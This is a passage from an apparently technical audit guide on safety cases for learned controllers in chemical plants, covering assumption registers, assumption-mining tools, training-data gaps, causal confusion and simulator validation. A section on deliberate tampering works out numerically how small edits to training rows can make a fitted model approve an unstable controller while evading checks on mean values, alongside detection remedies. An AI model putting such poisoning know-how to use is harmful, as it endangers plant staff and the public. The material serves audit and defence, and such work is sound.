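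These percentages describe how researchers write papers and may not reflect how engineers run plants. Li and colleagues note that page limits and writing conventions could explain some of the omissions. They labelled the assumptions by hand, with a second check on 10 to 20 percent of them, and they warn that the broad "system abstraction" label may include assumptions that belonged under other labels. They also left out research on security, real-time scheduling and people working with machines, so an auditor can learn little from the low count for human behaviour. Still, developers often cite research of this kind in their safety arguments, and an auditor should expect it to include few assumptions about sensors and the network itself.

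Li and colleagues' method is useful for reading a developer's documents. They searched for "assume" and for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that", and recorded what each paper gave as the consequence of a false assumption. An entry can be precise, as in one paper they surveyed on safe control when measurements go missing, where the safety guarantee holds only if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m.

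Many safety guarantees in the survey also held only for certain starting states, so the register should list those states and say how sensitive the result is to them. For random quantities, Li and colleagues recommend writing the guarantee in this form:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability covers chance during operation (Ω), and α is the accepted failure rate. The outer probability covers chance in collecting the data (D), and δ is the accepted chance that the data were misleading. The assumption "the feed stays within 5 K of 350 K" could mean always or on 99 percent of days, and which one is meant can change the decision about the controller.

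### Deriving assumptions from a model's behaviour

Reviews and checklists find only the assumptions that somebody thinks of. Several research groups have therefore written software that uses a model of a system to compute which inputs keep it safe.

Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, express these conditions in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. For example, G[0,10](T < 355) means that T stays below 355 throughout the first ten time units. Replacing G with F means that T is below 355 at least once in that period. Every such formula also has a robustness value. For the G formula, this value is 3 if the highest temperature in the period is 352, and −1 if it is 356.

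Their program first simulates the model with random input signals and labels each signal good or bad, depending on whether the output met the requirement. It then tries formula templates with blanks for the numbers, from short to long. For each template, it fills the blanks with a few different sets of values, computes the robustness of every signal for each set, and trains a decision tree on the results to separate good signals from bad. It then converts the tree into a readable formula. If the formula is accurate enough, an optimiser searches for a signal that satisfies it but breaks the requirement. The program adds any such signal to the bad examples and repeats the process. It stops when the optimiser finds no such signal within its budget of simulations.

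Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested the method on an oscillator they had built themselves, so they knew the right answer. Its output became too large if a second input fell below zero within 3 seconds of the first. After computing for 6,084 seconds, the program returned a condition with a 5-second window. They suggest that the training signals included no cases with an interval between 3 and 5 seconds. This error was safe because it made the condition stricter than necessary, but missing examples can also make a condition too loose.

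An automatic transmission model gave a more doubtful result. The requirement was an engine speed of at most 4,500 rpm and a vehicle speed of at most 120 mph. From 600 throttle signals, half of them for training, the program learned in 28 seconds that the throttle must stay below 40.4 between times 240 and 480. This condition classified 98 percent of the test signals correctly, but it puts no limit on the throttle before time 240. An auditor would want to know whether full throttle in that period is harmless or was just missing from the sampled signals, because a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists.

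*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing proof. Its tool, EPIcuRus, works on models in Simulink, a widely used program for designing control systems. EPIcuRus first runs a model checker, software that tries to prove that the model meets a requirement for all permitted inputs. If the requirement holds for every input or for none, there is no assumption to look for. Otherwise, EPIcuRus simulates the model on test inputs, 300 at a time in most of the experiments, and records which pass.

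Genetic programming then evolves a population of 500 candidate formulas over 100 generations, by swapping parts between good candidates and changing parts at random. Let s be the share of passing tests among those that satisfy a candidate, and i the share of all tests that satisfy it. The score is

fitness = s + ⌊s⌋·i

where ⌊s⌋ is 1 if s equals 1 and 0 otherwise. A formula therefore gets no credit for covering many inputs until it excludes every failed test. This matters because a condition such as "the feed is at exactly 350 K" could be safe and still be useless to a plant whose feed varies. Finally, the model checker tries to prove that the best formula guarantees the requirement. If it cannot, the loop continues with more tests.

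Gaaloul and colleagues started with 94 requirements for 12 models, 11 of them from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. The model checker could not handle 27 requirements, and it proved or refuted another 48 outright, so those 48 needed no assumption. The remaining 19, combined with different shapes of input signal, gave 32 problems. EPIcuRus made 100 attempts at each problem and found a proven assumption at least once for 31 of them, but only 47.9 percent of all 3,200 attempts succeeded. A single failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that no usable assumption exists. The models included one neural network, and neither of its two requirements reached the learning stage.

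One of the models, a controller for the flows in and out of two tanks, was close to process control. For one of its inputs, a run returned the condition "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", which was not safe, although "below 0.58 or at least 2" was. The lower boundaries differ by less than 1 percent, and every test the program had seen could be consistent with either condition.

The researchers also tested the method on industrial equipment, the attitude controller of a small satellite. They studied only this component because the model checker could not load the full satellite model, and they first had to replace 19 blocks by hand. The engineers' own assumption had ten terms. Over 100 runs, EPIcuRus usually found the two most influential terms, often with inaccurate coefficients, and the model checker could not prove any of the results. With settings that favoured simple formulas, the tool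 produced a proven but less informative assumption in about six hours. Writing down the engineers' assumption for comparison also exposed errors in the satellite's design documents, which the engineers then corrected. A plant audit could well find similar errors this way.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, remove the network and calculate what the rest of the system needs from it. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

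The calculation starts from a finite-state model of the controller and aircraft. The researchers first check that this system is safe when every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates take any value and mark the states that break a safety limit as errors. The algorithm works backwards from these, also marking every state from which the aircraft can reach an error whatever the network outputs next. It then removes the marked states and the steps leading to them, and the remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. A network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

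The resulting assumption can be small. With distance and heading each divided into three bands, the controller and aircraft together had 99 states, and the assumption, based on the estimates alone, had seven. With 101 distance bands, they had 92,709 states, and computing the 301-state assumption took 82 seconds. The number of states grows quickly with the detail of the model, which Păsăreanu and colleagues name as the method's main difficulty.

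The method also shows how wrong an estimate can safely be. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable, even though two of them are false, because all three lead the controller to turn left, which is correct. Plant engineers can apply the same reasoning to sensors. A sensor error matters only if it changes the command significantly, so the tolerable error can be much larger or much smaller than the sensor's normal accuracy.

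TaxiNet did not satisfy the assumption reliably. In a model with error rates measured on 11,108 images, when the aircraft was in the left-hand band, the network placed it in the middle one 68 percent of the time. The chance of violating the assumption at least once rose towards 1 as the run got longer, although more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

In that system the network supplies the measurements, whereas the reactor's network gives the commands. The corresponding calculation for the reactor would find every sequence of coolant temperatures that keeps it below 355 K. It would need a model that divides temperature and concentration into bands, and if the model's UA were wrong, the result would be wrong too. All three methods depend on their models in this way. They can find a limit on UA only if an engineer makes UA an input that the software may vary, and they cannot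 find a side reaction that the model leaves out. They are therefore best for quantifying assumptions that a hazard review has already named and for finding combinations of inputs that nobody considered.

### How much heat transfer the reactor can lose

A hand calculation gives the tolerance for one assumption in a small model. With the coolant at its 285 K limit, the spare cooling at 350 K is 65·UA − 2,500,000. It falls to zero when UA is 2,500,000/65, or about 38,500 J/(min K), so the reactor can lose at most 23 percent of its heat transfer.

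With a 30 percent loss, UA is 35,000 and the coldest coolant removes 35,000 × 65 = 2,275,000 J/min. The remaining 225,000 J/min heats the tank. Raising its contents by 1 K takes V·ρcp = 23,900 J, so the temperature starts to rise by about 9.4 K a minute. The reaction then speeds up, and the reactor passes 355 K in under 20 seconds. Slow fouling would not reach a 30 percent loss at 350 K, because the reactor would become uncontrollable soon after the loss passed 23 percent. But a partial failure of the coolant pump could reduce UA by 30 percent at once.

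The 23 percent is an upper limit for any controller, and a particular controller may tolerate much less. The limit for the 2 K rule, for example, is 13 percent. To find the limit for a learned controller, an engineer has to run simulations with the exact network intended for the plant, lowering UA in small steps until the requirement is no longer met.

Disturbances reduce the tolerance further, because at a 23 percent loss no cooling is left to stop a small rise in temperature from starting a runaway. The figures below come from the two balances. In the last two rows, the coolant jumps to 285 K at the moment of the disturbance, which is the best response any controller could give.

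| Disturbance | Requirement | Largest tolerable loss of heat transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hold 350 K | 23 percent |
| Feed 5 K warmer, permanently | Hold 350 K | 19 percent |
| Sudden rise of 2 K in the tank | Recover without passing 355 K | 17 percent |
| Sudden rise of 2 K and 0.1 mol/L in the tank | Recover without passing 355 K | 4 percent |

The last row uses the disturbance limits from Bo and colleagues' second test. At a loss of 5 percent, the same disturbance takes the reactor past 355 K after about 20 seconds. A plant exposed to such disturbances can tolerate almost no fouling, and one with a real cooling system that has a delay would tolerate even less.

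The choice between 17 and 4 percent depends on whether the concentration in the tank can jump by 0.1 mol/L. A sudden doubling of the feed's normal strength would raise it by that much in about six seconds, so the owner needs to find out whether the equipment that mixes the feed can cause this. If it can, the owner needs to change the equipment, provide colder coolant or keep the jacket almost perfectly clean. If it cannot, that limit becomes another assumption in the register, and the entry for UA must refer to it.

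### A complete register entry

The entry also needs a check that plant staff can carry out. In steady operation, they can calculate UA from the heat that the reaction releases and the temperature difference across the jacket:

UA = [q·H·(cf − c) + q·ρcp·(Tf − T)] / (T − Tc)

This formula does not use the rate constant, but it does depend on the laboratory analysis of c and on the thermometers. Near a 10 percent loss, an error of 0.01 mol/L in c changes the result by about 2 percent, and an error of 1 K in the temperature difference changes it by about another 2 percent. A measured loss of 10 percent could therefore be a real loss of 13 or 14 percent. An action limit of 10 percent leaves about three percentage points for fouling between checks before the loss reaches 17 percent.

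The entry below assumes that the feed equipment cannot deliver double-strength feed. The names of posts and the weekly interval are examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | UA is at least 45,000 J/(min K) whenever the learned controller is running |
| Safety claim it supports | The reactor temperature stays below 355 K |
| Source | The simulator uses the clean-jacket value of 50,000; the HAZOP found the deviation "less heat removed" |
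| Tolerance | A loss of 23 percent without disturbances and 17 percent after a sudden rise of 2 K; replace with the network's own figure from simulator runs if that is lower |
| Related assumptions | Coolant reaches 285 K without significant delay; the feed cannot arrive at double strength; fouling takes less than 3 percentage points of UA a week |
| Check | Calculate UA every week in steady operation, with a fresh laboratory analysis of c, and keep the trend |
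| Owner | The process engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system |
| Consequence if false | At a loss of 18 percent, a sudden rise of 2 K takes the reactor past 355 K in about half a minute, even with maximum cooling |
| Action at the limit | Shut down the reactor and clean the jacket; do not rely on the 2 K rule as a fallback, because it reaches 355 K at a loss of 13 percent |

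## Checking the training data and the measurements behind them

The weekly check on UA depends on thermometers and a laboratory analysis, which also produced the records that developers use to train controllers and tune simulators. An auditor has to find out which plant conditions those records leave out and whether the developers interpreted the readings correctly.

### What plant records leave out

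Plant records mostly describe steady operation. A year of one-minute records has 525,600 rows, and two eight-hour start-ups account for only 960 of them, or 0.18 percent. Suppose a network that predicts the reactor temperature is typically wrong by 1 K in steady operation and by 10 K during start-up. Its root-mean-square error over the year is 1.09 K, so the overall score barely reflects the start-up errors. The auditor should ask for the error in each operating mode separately.

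Plant records contain few emergencies. The safety instrumented system usually ends an emergency by stopping a feed, so the records contain a shutdown but no example of a recovery. Developers may then delete the shutdown data because it looks like outliers. An auditor should ask for the deletion rules and the deleted rows. Feed from an occasional supplier may also be rare in the records, appearing for only a few days in several years.

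The records also contain nothing about actions that operators never took. If operators never set the coolant below 290 K, nobody can learn from the records how the reactor and the chiller behave at 285 K. Yet the tolerance for UA in the register depends on the controller being able to use 285 K.

Operators know about many of these gaps. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries, lists safety-related edge cases among the data that are hard to capture and says that capturing them requires operators' expertise. A practical method is to have operators name every mode the plant can enter, then count how many hours of each the records contain. If a mode has too few hours, the developer needs evidence from elsewhere,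 or the owner has to exclude that mode from the operating envelope and leave it to the fallback controller.

### Four properties to check

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a staged procedure for building a safety argument for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Its data stage uses four properties, which the table applies to the reactor.

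| Property | Question | Check on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data match the conditions in which the controller will run? | List every equipment change since the records began, and mark the rows that each change made out of date |
| Accuracy | Do the data agree with the true values? | In steady operation, compare the heat released, calculated from laboratory concentrations, with the heat the coolant carries away, calculated from its flow and temperature rise |
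| Balance | Does each condition have a suitable share of the data? | Count the hours in each operating mode and measure the network's error in each |
| Completeness | Do the data cover the operating envelope? | Divide feed temperature, feed concentration, reactor temperature and UA into bands, and look for empty combinations |

The completeness check has to cover combinations of conditions. Records may include warm feed and a fouled jacket but never both at once, and the reactor tolerates less fouling when the feed is warm. Dividing each of the four quantities into five bands gives 625 combinations. A year of hourly rows would put about 14 in each if they were evenly spread, but a well-controlled plant spends nearly all its time in a few of them. Older records can fill some of the gaps, but they are less relevant if the equipment has changed since.

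Imrie and colleagues apply the same properties when a simulator generates the data. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness), and give the network inputs that mirror those of the deployed system (relevance). Balance depends on the training plan, which should make the network explore and revisit states where appropriate.

Imrie and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated delivery vehicle, placing the vehicle, goal and obstacle at random. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.8 percent of ordinary verification trials, just above the required 60 percent. When trials started close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6 percent, and the average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 to 23.5 steps, above the limit of 20. Giving every starting position an equal chance may have balanced the training data but provided too little training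 on the difficult positions. Imrie and colleagues also note that the reward influences which states the network explores, so the data may need checking again if the reward changes.

### Data recorded under feedback

Even accurate records can mislead if somebody was correcting the plant while the instruments recorded it. Let y be a measurement's deviation from its setpoint and u the corrective action, and suppose that the true process follows

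y(next) = 1.2y + 0.5u

Without correction, the deviation y grows by 20 percent a step. Operators always applied the correction u = −y, so every recorded step follows y(next) = 1.2y − 0.5y = 0.7y. The false model 0.9y + 0.2u fits the records equally well, because 0.9y − 0.2y is also 0.7y. So does every model of the form (0.7 + b)y + b·u, for any b. More records of this kind would not distinguish these models, since u equals −y in every row. Random disturbances would not either, because the operators responded to them by the same rule.

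Suppose a developer wants a gentler controller and tries u = −0.2y. The false model predicts 0.9y − 0.04y = 0.86y, so the deviation should shrink to about 5 percent of its initial size in 20 steps. The plant follows 1.2y − 0.1y = 1.1y, so the deviation instead grows to almost seven times its initial size. An optimiser can also choose a controller that is too strong. In the false model, u = −4.5y removes the deviation in a single step, but on the plant it gives −1.05y, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 5 percent at each step.

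Testing the model on records held back from training cannot reveal the error, because u = −y in those records too. Similarly, as the reactor's jacket fouls, integral action lowers the coolant temperature and holds the reactor at 350 K. A program searching the reactor's records for correlations would find none between coolant and reactor temperature, even though the coolant holds the reactor temperature steady.

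The most direct remedy is to add a small, known test signal d to the usual action, so that u = −y + d. The plant then follows 0.7y + 0.5d, whereas the false model predicts 0.7y + 0.2d. Suppose ordinary disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 per step and d switches randomly between +0.1 and −0.1. After 100 steps, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.1/(0.1 × √100) = 0.1, so the true effect of 0.5 is three standard errors from the false model's 0.2. The test makes y fluctuate about 12 percent more than usual. On a real plant, it needs an operator present and limits at which it stops.

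Physical knowledge can rule out false models without a test. If a design calculation puts b, the effect of u, between 0.4 and 0.6, the weak action gives a multiplier of 0.7 + 0.8b, which lies between 1.02 and 1.18. The engineers still do not know b exactly, but they know that the weak action is unsafe because the multiplier is above 1 across the whole range.

Developers can also limit training to actions that the data support. With u = −k·y the multiplier is 0.7 + b(1 − k), so b matters little when k is close to the operators' value of 1. If b is known to be between 0 and 1, every k between 0.7 and 2.7 is stable. Some methods for training on fixed records have a similar effect because they penalise actions that are rare in the data. The drawback is that the controller stays close to what operators already did and has no data to guide it when a disturbance requires an action they never needed.

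### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A network that imitates operators can make a related mistake by treating an effect of their actions as the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

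Their experiments used simple simulated tasks: a car climbing out of a valley, a hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but one also received the demonstrator's previous action. Both types predicted demonstrations held back from training almost perfectly. When the networks controlled the task themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower prediction error but a worse score.

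De Haan and colleagues also cited an earlier study of driving in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted driving data held back from training better than a network without it, but averaged more collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), with a wide spread around both averages.

A network can closely match the operators' setpoints in plant records without learning when to change them. Suppose operators change a setpoint once every half hour and the records have a row every six seconds. A network that only repeats the setpoint from the previous row would match the operators in 299 of every 300 rows, or 99.7 percent, even though it never responds to plant conditions.

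As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by experiment. They either ran the network with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked an expert what to do in states where the subsets led to different actions. Running the network worked within tens of episodes on the two simpler tasks, while the expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. For a plant, the trial runs would have to take place in a simulator. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, and 20 inputs give more than a million, so the method estimates the value of each input instead of trying every subset.

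*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrowed the problem to networks that copy the previous action, which it called the copycat problem. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argued that the failures in these experiments had no hidden cause, since the network could observe every relevant variable. In their account, a small mistake takes the network into states that the demonstrator rarely visited, where it makes further mistakes. If the network errs in 0.1 percent of situations, a run of 1,000 steps should contain about one error. But the worst-case bound grows with the square of the run's length, so it allows 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 errors, or one at every step.

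The dispute affects what an auditor should ask for. If Spencer and colleagues are right, varied records help, and a good simulator can correct the network without new demonstrations as long as the demonstrator visited every state that the network will reach. Recovery from dangerous states does not meet this condition, because plant operators avoid those states. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a truly unrecorded cause would do damage even with unlimited data. For example, an operator might lower the coolant after a phone call about the feed. The remedy in that case is to record the information or interview the operators.

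*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) offers another way to deal with a hidden influence, based partly on the assumption that the influence stops having an effect after k steps. This assumption belongs in the register. It may hold for a gust of wind on a cooling tower, but it may fail for an unrecorded change of feed, which can last for days.

Other remedies also have limits. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the starting state to find which inputs to hide from the network, and tested this on two simple simulated systems. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) built the search for relevant inputs into a robot's training. The robot's encoded camera image contained 153,600 numbers, far too many for the program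 to try every subset.

Recent findings on how much networks copy their past actions depend on the type of network. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a small program could predict each action from the one before, both in the demonstrations and in the trained network's own runs. Networks trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the demonstrators, as would be expected if they were copying past actions. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, had the opposite fault and made too little use of past actions. An auditor could run the same comparison on operator records and simulator runs.

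*BPP* (2026), another robotics paper, adds that long histories can contain irrelevant patterns other than past actions. But Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained and tested nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that longer histories did less harm than earlier papers had claimed. The harm depended on the task and the network's design, and shrank with more data. They think no one has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion explains failures of diffusion policies.

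These experiments used games, driving simulators and robots, so how often the problem occurs in plants is unknown. A simple test is to hold the simulated plant state fixed and change only the previous command that the network receives. If the network's output follows the previous command but hardly reacts to a change in temperature, it has probably learned to copy that command.

### From the sensor to the training table

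A number in a training table has passed through a sensor, a transmitter, a control system and usually a historian, the database that stores plant measurements. An error at any of these points becomes part of what the network learns.

If the reactor's thermometer drifts until it reads 5 K low, a controller with integral action keeps the reading at 350 K while the reactor settles at 355 K, its limit. The coolant ends up only 1.3 K colder than before. The weekly calculation would then give a UA of about 57,000 J/(min K), more than a clean jacket can have, so staff would know that a measurement is wrong. But if the jacket had also lost about 12 percent of its heat transfer, the two effects would cancel and the calculation would give a normal-looking 50,000. Staff therefore also need to compare the thermometer with a second one.

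Replacing a sensor can make a learned controller perform worse, even when the new sensor is more accurate. A network trained on temperature readings that were 1 K low has learned commands that suited those readings. Given accurate readings, it will act as if the temperature were 1 K higher than it is. An auditor should look for sudden shifts in the recorded data and compare them with the maintenance log. After deployment, the controller should be checked again whenever a sensor is replaced.

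Delays matter both in the training data and in live operation. If staff enter a laboratory result half an hour after taking the sample and the historian stores the time of entry, the training data pair each concentration with the wrong temperature. In live operation, with coolant that responds immediately, the 2 K rule becomes unstable in the linearised balances once the temperature reading arrives about nine seconds late, which is one and a half of the six-second control intervals that Bo and colleagues used.

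Many data historians save space by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.5 K, a reactor held within half a kelvin appears to have a constant temperature while its coolant keeps changing, and a network trained on these records could learn that the coolant has no effect. Filling the gaps with straight lines creates a different error. Suppose the historian stored 350 K at 12:00 and 352 K at 12:10, but the reactor warmed at 12:09. The interpolated value for 12:05 is 351 K, so the training data show warming before it happened, which no live sensor could do. The auditor should obtain a few days of uncompressed readings and compare them with the training table.

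Training data often record only the command, not the action that followed. Suppose a sticking valve in the simple process above carries out the usual action but does not respond to half of the added test moves. The estimated effect of u falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the fitted model becomes 0.95y + 0.25u. This model is also false, even though the test was meant to expose the earlier false model. It predicts 0.90y for the weak action that makes the real process diverge. Engineers should measure the valve's position, or the resulting flow, and train on that instead of the command.

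### Deliberate tampering

An attacker can introduce the same errors on purpose, either in the stored records (data poisoning) or in the live signals. CISA advises owners to protect their data against intentional and accidental poisoning, and to know where the training data are, who can read or change them, and what access vendors have. It also recommends sending data out of the plant network without giving outside systems lasting access to that network.

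An attacker may need to change very little, as a numerical experiment on the simple process shows. Suppose the training table holds the results of the test with d = ±0.1, and the attacker wants the fitted effect of u to be 0.2 instead of 0.5. In each altered row, the attacker shifts the stored next value of y slightly in the opposite direction to the test move.

| Share of rows altered | Shift in each altered row | Shift relative to ordinary disturbances |
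|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.03 | 0.3 times |
| 20 percent | 0.15 | 1.5 times |
| 10 percent | 0.30 | 3 times |

On average, each of these attacks produces exactly the false model 0.9y + 0.2u, under which the weak action is approved. An attacker who can edit the whole table needs shifts of less than a third of the normal disturbance. Because the test moves go up and down equally often, the shifts cancel in the average, so checking mean values would not reveal them. Comparing the table with a copy made before the attack that developers and vendors cannot edit would expose the changes. Repeating the test on the plant is slower, but it does not rely on any stored data.

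A false reading from a live sensor can do immediate damage. If an attacker replays a 350 K signal while the reactor is at 351 K, the 2 K rule leaves the coolant at 300 K, and the reactor passes 355 K in about 25 seconds. The replayed signal passes any statistical check on that sensor alone. Training a network with false readings, as Montana and colleagues did, does not protect it from errors of every size.

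CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, including their own senses, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. It also warns that when an AI system is in active control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. On this reactor, 25 seconds would leave operators almost no time, so the comparison between sensors would have to be automatic, for instance using a second thermometer on a separate signal path. The guidance is voluntary and includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work.

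### Outdated documents read by a language model

*LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes having a large language model read equipment descriptions and operating procedures before training starts. The model turns them into cards, each of which records which measurement an action affects, in which direction and after what delay. The cards then stay fixed and shape how the training program evaluates actions. The language model takes no part in running the plant.

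An outdated document can cause several kinds of error. Suppose a procedure says a higher signal opens the coolant valve, but maintenance staff have since replaced the valve with one that closes when the signal rises. The card then has the wrong direction. The program can use recent measurements to scale the strength of a documented relation by a factor between 0 and 2, but not to reverse its sign. If the documented delay is out of date, the program looks for the response in the wrong period and may attribute an unrelated change to the action. If it finds no recent evidence, it keeps the documented relation at its normal strength.

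Zong and colleagues require each card to cite the passage it came from, so that someone can check it. They want developers to withhold and revalidate cards that rest on outdated or conflicting documents. They also warn that feedback, unseen disturbances and sensor errors can distort the apparent effect of an action. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the method improves control or how much damage a wrong card would do. An auditor can check each card against the current drawings and the date of the last equipment change, then confirm the direction and delay with a small test move on the plant.

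## Checking the simulator

A simulator is a set of equations and a program that solves them, and either can be wrong. An auditor should therefore check first that the program solves the equations correctly (verification), then that the equations describe this plant (validation). The order matters because an engineer could otherwise adjust UA until a faulty program reproduces the plant records. The incorrect UA would then hide the fault, and the close match would look like evidence that the simulator works.

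### Does the code solve its equations?

The most convincing test is a case with a known answer. With the reaction switched off, the stirred-tank reactor's heat balance is simple enough to solve by hand. A tank at 350 K, with feed at 350 K and coolant at 300 K, cools towards 316.2 K and should be at 341.0 K after six seconds. The simplest numerical scheme, Euler's method, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the time step and adds the result to the current value. On this case it gives:

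| Steps used to cover six seconds | Temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One of 6 s | 339.5 K | 1.46 K |
| Two of 3 s | 340.3 K | 0.65 K |
| Four of 1.5 s | 340.7 K | 0.31 K |

The error roughly halves each time, as it should with this method. If the error stayed the same with shorter steps, that would point to a mistake in the code, such as entering a rate per minute where the program uses a rate per second.

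With the reaction switched on, there is no exact answer, but comparing runs with two different step lengths shows how large the numerical error is. In the runaway from 351 K, the reactor passes 355 K after about 28 seconds when simulated with six-second Euler steps, and after about 25 seconds in an accurate solution. The difference is small, but it makes the reactor look safer than it is because the simulated runaway is too slow.

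The code around the equations also needs checking, because it determines when an episode ends and how many points the controller earns. Suppose the controller loses 1 point for every step away from the setpoint, and the program ends the episode with a 100-point penalty when the temperature passes the limit. A controller that spends 200 steps trying to stabilise a disturbed reactor then loses 200 points, while one that lets the reactor run away after five steps loses only 105, so training favours the runaway. A quick way to find such faults is to run deliberately bad controllers, such as one that never adjusts the coolant, and confirm that they score badly.

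### Do the equations describe this plant?

Plants usually have data that can validate a simulation and, if necessary, improve it, as Asprion (2020) points out for distillation in *Modeling, Simulation, and Optimization 4.0 for a Distillation Column*. But most of those data come from steady operation, which leaves important parameters undetermined. Records of the reactor at a constant 350 K establish that the rate constant k is 1.0 per minute at that temperature, but not how quickly k rises with temperature, which depends on E/R. A simulator with E/R = 7,500 K and k0 = 2.0 × 10⁹ per minute would fit these records just as well as one with the true values of 8,750 K and 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per minute. If the temperature rises to 351 K and the coolant stays at 300 K, the simulator with the wrong values takes about 37 seconds to pass 355 K, whereas the plant takes 25.

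Validation therefore needs step tests, in which an engineer changes one input suddenly and records how the plant responds. This reactor runs away if nothing corrects it, so the conventional controller has to stay on while the engineer adds a step of, say, 1 K to the controller's coolant command. Before fitting the simulator, the engineers should set aside some of the tests for validation. These should be whole tests rather than individual rows, because rows recorded six seconds apart are nearly identical, and a model fitted to one row will predict its neighbour well even if it is wrong about everything else.

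The comparison has to cover the transient as well as the average. Suppose the simulator's coolant responds immediately, but the real cooling system has a time constant of six seconds. With the 2 K rule in control, the linearised balances settle about 0.6 K warmer after the 1 K step in both cases, so comparing averages would show no difference. Before they settle, however, each temperature peak, measured from the final value, is about 10 percent as high as the previous one in the simulator and about 41 percent as high on the plant. Before they see the results, the engineers should therefore write down acceptable differences for the peaks' height, timing and rate of decay, and for the final value.

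Each fitted parameter also needs a range. For E/R, the range is every value that reproduces the test results within measurement error, and it will be wide if every test stayed within 1 K of 350 K. The safety claim has to hold for every combination of parameter values that fits the test results within that error, because the best-fitting combination may not be the true one.

The last item is a list of what the simulator leaves out, with an estimate of how much each omission affects the results and in which direction. For the reactor, the list would include the lag in the cooling system, incomplete mixing and any side reaction that starts at higher temperatures. It would also include the tank's steel wall, which stores heat and so slows a runaway but also delays the effect of colder coolant. Each omission goes in the register as an assumption.

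### How training exploits simulator errors

A simulator can match nearly all recorded operation and still be unsafe for training a controller. A training program tries an enormous number of action sequences and keeps those that score well. Some score well only because the simulator is wrong in the states they lead to, and the training program cannot distinguish these from the good ones.

For example, suppose a network is trained in the simulator with the low E/R, with a noisy thermometer and a reward that penalizes each coolant move to limit wear. Waiting after a small temperature rise then avoids unnecessary moves, because many small rises are only noise. In the simulator, the network can wait 30 seconds after a real rise to 351 K. The reactor reaches just under 354 K and full cooling brings it back, so the network learns that waiting is safe. On the plant, the reactor would be above 357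 K by then. The steady records could not have exposed the error because they contain no case in which anyone left a rise uncorrected for 30 seconds.

The more strategies a search compares, the more the simulator tends to overrate the best-scoring one. Suppose 100 strategies perform equally well on the plant, and the simulator's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The strategy with the highest simulated score is then overrated by 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 strategies, it is overrated by about 3.9 points on average. This happens even though the simulator is unbiased, because selecting the highest score also selects for favourable errors.

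Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulator-trained controllers on real equipment. They trained two networks to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart, using the same algorithm and network design. One trained on a detailed model of their laboratory cart. The other trained on a simplified model that left out friction-like damping and some rotational energy and replaced the nonlinear equations with linear approximations. Each network trained until it could keep the pendulum up for about 20 simulated seconds.

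On the real cart, the network trained on the simplified model failed in three of five runs, although nobody disturbed the equipment in any of them. The pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart left the track after about 4 seconds in another and almost 30 in a third. In the other two, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but both it and the cart shook constantly. The network trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum steady and recovered when the researchers' taps tilted it by up to about 14 degrees, though more slowly in one direction than the other.

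The weaker network showed little sign of a problem when it was run in the detailed model. The cart's path looked much the same as in the model the network had trained on, except that the cart swung slightly past its 0.2-metre limit. The difference was clearer when Xu and Tran simulated 80,979 starting states, most of them chosen near states from which control had already succeeded. The weaker network stabilised 33 percent of them in the model it had trained on and 20 percent in the detailed model, where the other network stabilised 57 percent. An auditor can ask for the same comparison whenever a more detailed simulator exists, and it takes only computing time.

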